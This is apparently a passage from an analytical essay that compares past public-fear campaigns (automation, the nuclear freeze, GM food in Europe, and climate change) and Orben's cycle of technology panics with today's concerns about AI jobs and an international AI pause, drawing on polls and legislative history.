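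The campaign did not win a nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a weakened version in May 1983, but the Senate rejected the freeze that October. These votes could not have bound President Reagan, who opposed a freeze, and no American law could have bound the Soviet Union. In 1984, Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze.

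Some of the most frightening messages came too late to help. Powell describes how the astronomer Carl Sagan bypassed normal scientific review to publicize "nuclear winter", the hypothesis that smoke from burning cities would darken and chill the planet. Sagan's campaign began within days of the Senate vote, and the television film *The Day After* followed three weeks later. About 100 million Americans watched it, but a national survey taken just before and after the broadcast found little change in political opinions.

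Historians disagree about whether the campaign had a less direct effect. In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, gives public pressure much of the credit for the change in Reagan's policy. Others credit Gorbachev, or the American build-up that the campaign opposed. The campaign probably made arms control more attractive to politicians, but it had asked for a different treaty.

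### Genetically modified food in Europe

Two events in 1996 made genetically modified (GM) crops controversial in Europe. In March, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef, after years of insisting that beef was safe. That autumn, the first large shipments of American GM soybeans arrived, mixed with ordinary soybeans and unlabeled. The cattle disease had given people a reason to doubt official assurances about food, even though it had nothing to do with genetic modification.

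In the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, support for genetically modified (GM) food among Britons with an opinion fell from about two-thirds in 1996 to just under half in 1999. In France, it fell from just over half to about a third. Few people had a detailed picture of the danger. Only about a third of Europeans correctly rejected the statement that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do.

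Campaigners could offer these people two simple demands, labeling GM food and ending new approvals. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth organized protests, and a French farmers' union destroyed GM crops. Supermarkets then removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. GM food was not a leading election issue in most of Europe, but shoppers could oppose it by buying a different brand. Supermarkets had little to gain from defending an ingredient that saved their customers almost nothing.

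The EU's voting rules also helped opponents of GM crops. Approving a new crop required 62 of member governments' 87 votes, so 26 votes could block it. In June 1999, France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg, which together had 30 votes, declared that they would oppose new approvals until stricter rules on labeling and tracing were in place. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could legally have pushed approvals through anyway, but it stopped trying. The EU approved no new GM crop or food of this kind between October 1998 and May 2004, by which time it had new labeling rules. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the delay had broken trade rules.

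The campaign won the labels it demanded, but that does not mean they reduced the risk people feared. Large reviews, including one by the US National Academies in 2016, have found no evidence that eating approved GM crops is more dangerous than eating ordinary ones. Some opponents had other reasons, such as concern about corporate control of seeds or a wish to know what they were eating, and labels did serve that wish.

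### Climate change

Decades of surveys on climate change make it possible to compare worry, policy support and priority. In joint surveys by Yale and George Mason universities in 2023, about two-thirds of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming. In Pew's surveys that year, 69% favored steps to make the country carbon neutral by 2050, but only 37% called climate change a top priority for the president and Congress. It ranked 17th of 21 issues.

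Public worry about global warming and the priority people give it have both changed over time. In Gallup's surveys, the share who worried "a great deal" about it rose from about 25% in 2011 to 45% in 2017. In Pew's, the share who called it a top priority rose from 30% in 2009 to 52% in 2020, although the wording changed, and then fell to 37%. Views also differ by party. In 2023, 59% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans considered climate change a top priority, so it could be a leading issue for Democratic candidates even if it was a minor one nationally.

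Support also depends on what a policy costs. Polls usually find that most Americans support taxing fossil fuel companies for their emissions. But in Washington State, one of the more environmentally minded states, 59% of voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and 57% rejected a carbon fee in 2018. The 2016 measure also divided environmental groups, some of which disliked how it would use the money.

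Climate campaigners have had large organizations for decades, but their main demand in Washington has shifted among a treaty, a price on carbon and public investment in clean energy. A bill to cap emissions passed the House in 2009 but never reached a vote in the Senate. In 2022, Congress approved about $370 billion in climate and energy spending, mostly as subsidies, which spared voters a visible new tax. Congress repealed many of those subsidies in 2025, after control of the government changed hands.

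In Britain, Friends of the Earth began campaigning in 2005 for a law that would require the government to cut emissions steadily. The main parties came to support the idea, and only a handful of members of Parliament voted against the resulting Climate Change Act in 2008. Governments have since argued over how to meet its targets, but the campaign shows that worry about a slow and complicated danger can lead to a specific law.

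Worried people may also underestimate how many others agree with them. In 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues published a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries, in which 89% wanted their government to do more about climate change and 69% said they would give 1% of their income to help. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of people in their country would give that much. Someone who thinks few others would contribute has less reason to join a campaign.

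### The cycle of technology panics

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) argues that societies keep repeating the same fears about new technology, mostly on behalf of children. In 1941, for example, the pediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Later generations had similar fears about comic books, television, video games and social media.

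Orben's cycle has four stages. First, people blame a new technology for a problem that already troubles them, such as teenage violence. Politicians then take up the fear, which brings them publicity, and leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no general theory from earlier technologies, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether the technology harms "children". Finally, the answers arrive too late to guide policy, and a newer technology takes over the public's attention. By this account, the fear of radio ended because television came along, though no one had settled whether radio was harmful.

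The automation case partly fits. Congress asked a panel of experts to study a public fear, and the panel reported after most people had lost interest. But a war and a stronger economy ended that fear, and no newer technology has displaced the fear of nuclear weapons or climate change.

Some writers cite past panics about technology as a reason to hold off on regulating AI. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) call the alarm about generative AI a familiar "tech panic" and urge policymakers to wait until the hysteria dissipates before making new rules. They wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology.

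Repeated alarm about technology doesn't show that each alarm was mistaken. Suppose that people panic about every new technology and that one in ten does serious harm. Nine alarms in ten would then be false, but anyone who ignored them all would also ignore the true one. The alarm would be no evidence either way, so people would have to examine the technology itself. Lists of past panics are also selective, because writers tend to use the word "panic" only for fears that now look silly. In the 1920s, public health experts correctly warned that leaded gasoline would poison people, but the United States didn't ban it for road vehicles until 1996.

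A fear can also correctly predict a harm but get its timing wrong. According to The American Interest, automation began to seriously harm American industry after the recession of 1973–74, when hardly anyone was still debating it. The economist Lawrence Summers was taught as a student that only "stupid people" thought technology could cause lasting unemployment. He later reconsidered, saying "Suppose the stupid people were right," according to Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now*.

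Orben expects that truly harmful technologies will appear sooner or later, and warns that a technology becomes harder to control once society has adapted to it. She suggests that governments act early on incomplete evidence, monitor the results and correct their mistakes. Grady and Castro recommend nearly the opposite, although they start from the same history of exaggerated fears.

### What the successful campaigns had

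The four cases differ in what set off the fear, what people asked for, who organized them, and who had the power to grant their requests.

| Case | Triggering event | Main demand | Who carried it | Who could grant it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Recession of 1960–61 | None that all sides shared, beyond a study | Unions, senators and intellectuals, who disagreed | Congress and the president |
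| Nuclear freeze | Breakdown of relations with the Soviet Union | Both countries stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons | A national network of local groups and churches | The president and the Soviet government together |
| GM food in Europe | Mad cow disease and unlabeled soybeans, 1996 | Label it and approve no more | Environmental groups, farmers and supermarkets | A minority of EU governments, if the Commission gave way |
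| Climate change in the US | No single event | Changed over time | Many groups, sometimes divided | Congress, but other countries also had to cut emissions |

A triggering event seems to help a fear get attention, but it doesn't explain which demands succeeded, since automation and the freeze both had one. A simple demand isn't enough either. The freeze was probably the simplest demand and had the most impressive organization, but it failed because it needed the consent of two governments that distrusted each other.

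Opponents of GM food needed agreement from the fewest people. They also wanted to stop something that had barely started, so few Europeans had to give anything up. Climate campaigners in the United States want to change how people already heat their homes and travel, and any senator from a coal state has a reason to resist.

Four famous cases are too few to prove a rule. They also leave out fears that never became famous because nobody organized around them, and those cases might show that some other condition matters more. Whether a response succeeded also depends on what people wanted from it. The automation commission gave a careful answer to the question of whether machines were causing mass unemployment, but someone who wanted jobs for displaced workers would call it a failure.

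### How well the comparisons with AI hold up

Writers on AI compare it with automation more often than with the other cases, probably because both raise fears about jobs. At a congressional briefing reported by the American Historical Association, the historian Amy Bix pointed out that the word "Luddite" comes from English handloom weavers who opposed machines. In *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now*, the economist Shiller finds fears about jobs throughout much of the last two centuries. Some of these fears were about dull work and a loss of independence, which can harm workers even when nobody loses a job.

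Fortune (June 2026) reported Shiller's argument that people had repeatedly feared more job losses than occurred. Journalists called the downturn of 1957–58 the "Automation Recession", although economists later considered it an ordinary slump. Shiller worries that people are making the same mistake about AI, and that their fear may be worsening a weak job market. His argument is a good reason to be careful about blaming AI for layoffs now, but we can infer little from it about what more capable systems will do.

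The commission's reassuring conclusion also depended on people having other work to move to. When machines took over one task, growing demand created jobs in others. The United States had only about 16,000 computers in the mid-1960s, and they were spreading slowly and doing a narrow range of work. Advanced AI would, by definition, match people at most intellectual tasks, including many of the tasks in newly created jobs.

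Comparisons of public opinion have problems too. Marist compares the 8% who felt threatened by automation in 1965 with the 56% who told Quinnipiac in 2025 that AI would reduce job opportunities, but the first question was about people's own work and the second about the whole country. A fairer comparison is with the 41% of American workers who worried in early 2026 about losing their own job or hours to AI. That is still about five times the 1965 share, although someone can be "somewhat worried" without feeling threatened.

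GovAI's *Trend across time* is a closer match. Between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation asked eight times whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. When researchers asked about "automation and AI" in 2018, about as many people disagreed as before, but agreement had fallen by 12 percentage points since 2003 and "don't know" had risen by 18. Some of this change may be due to the survey moving from the telephone to the internet. The researchers also varied whether the question referred to the next 10, 20 or 50 years, and the answers did not differ significantly. The time frame should have mattered if people were forecasting the progress of AI, so many were probably expressing a general attitude.

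The nuclear freeze is a closer parallel for an international pause in AI development. Both require rivals to stop at the same time, and both are easy to explain. But governments owned the nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. Satellites could also count missile silos more easily than inspectors could tell what a data center is training. The 1982 polls suggest that pollsters could better measure support for a pause by asking about it twice, once as a simple proposal and once with a warning that another country might cheat without being caught.
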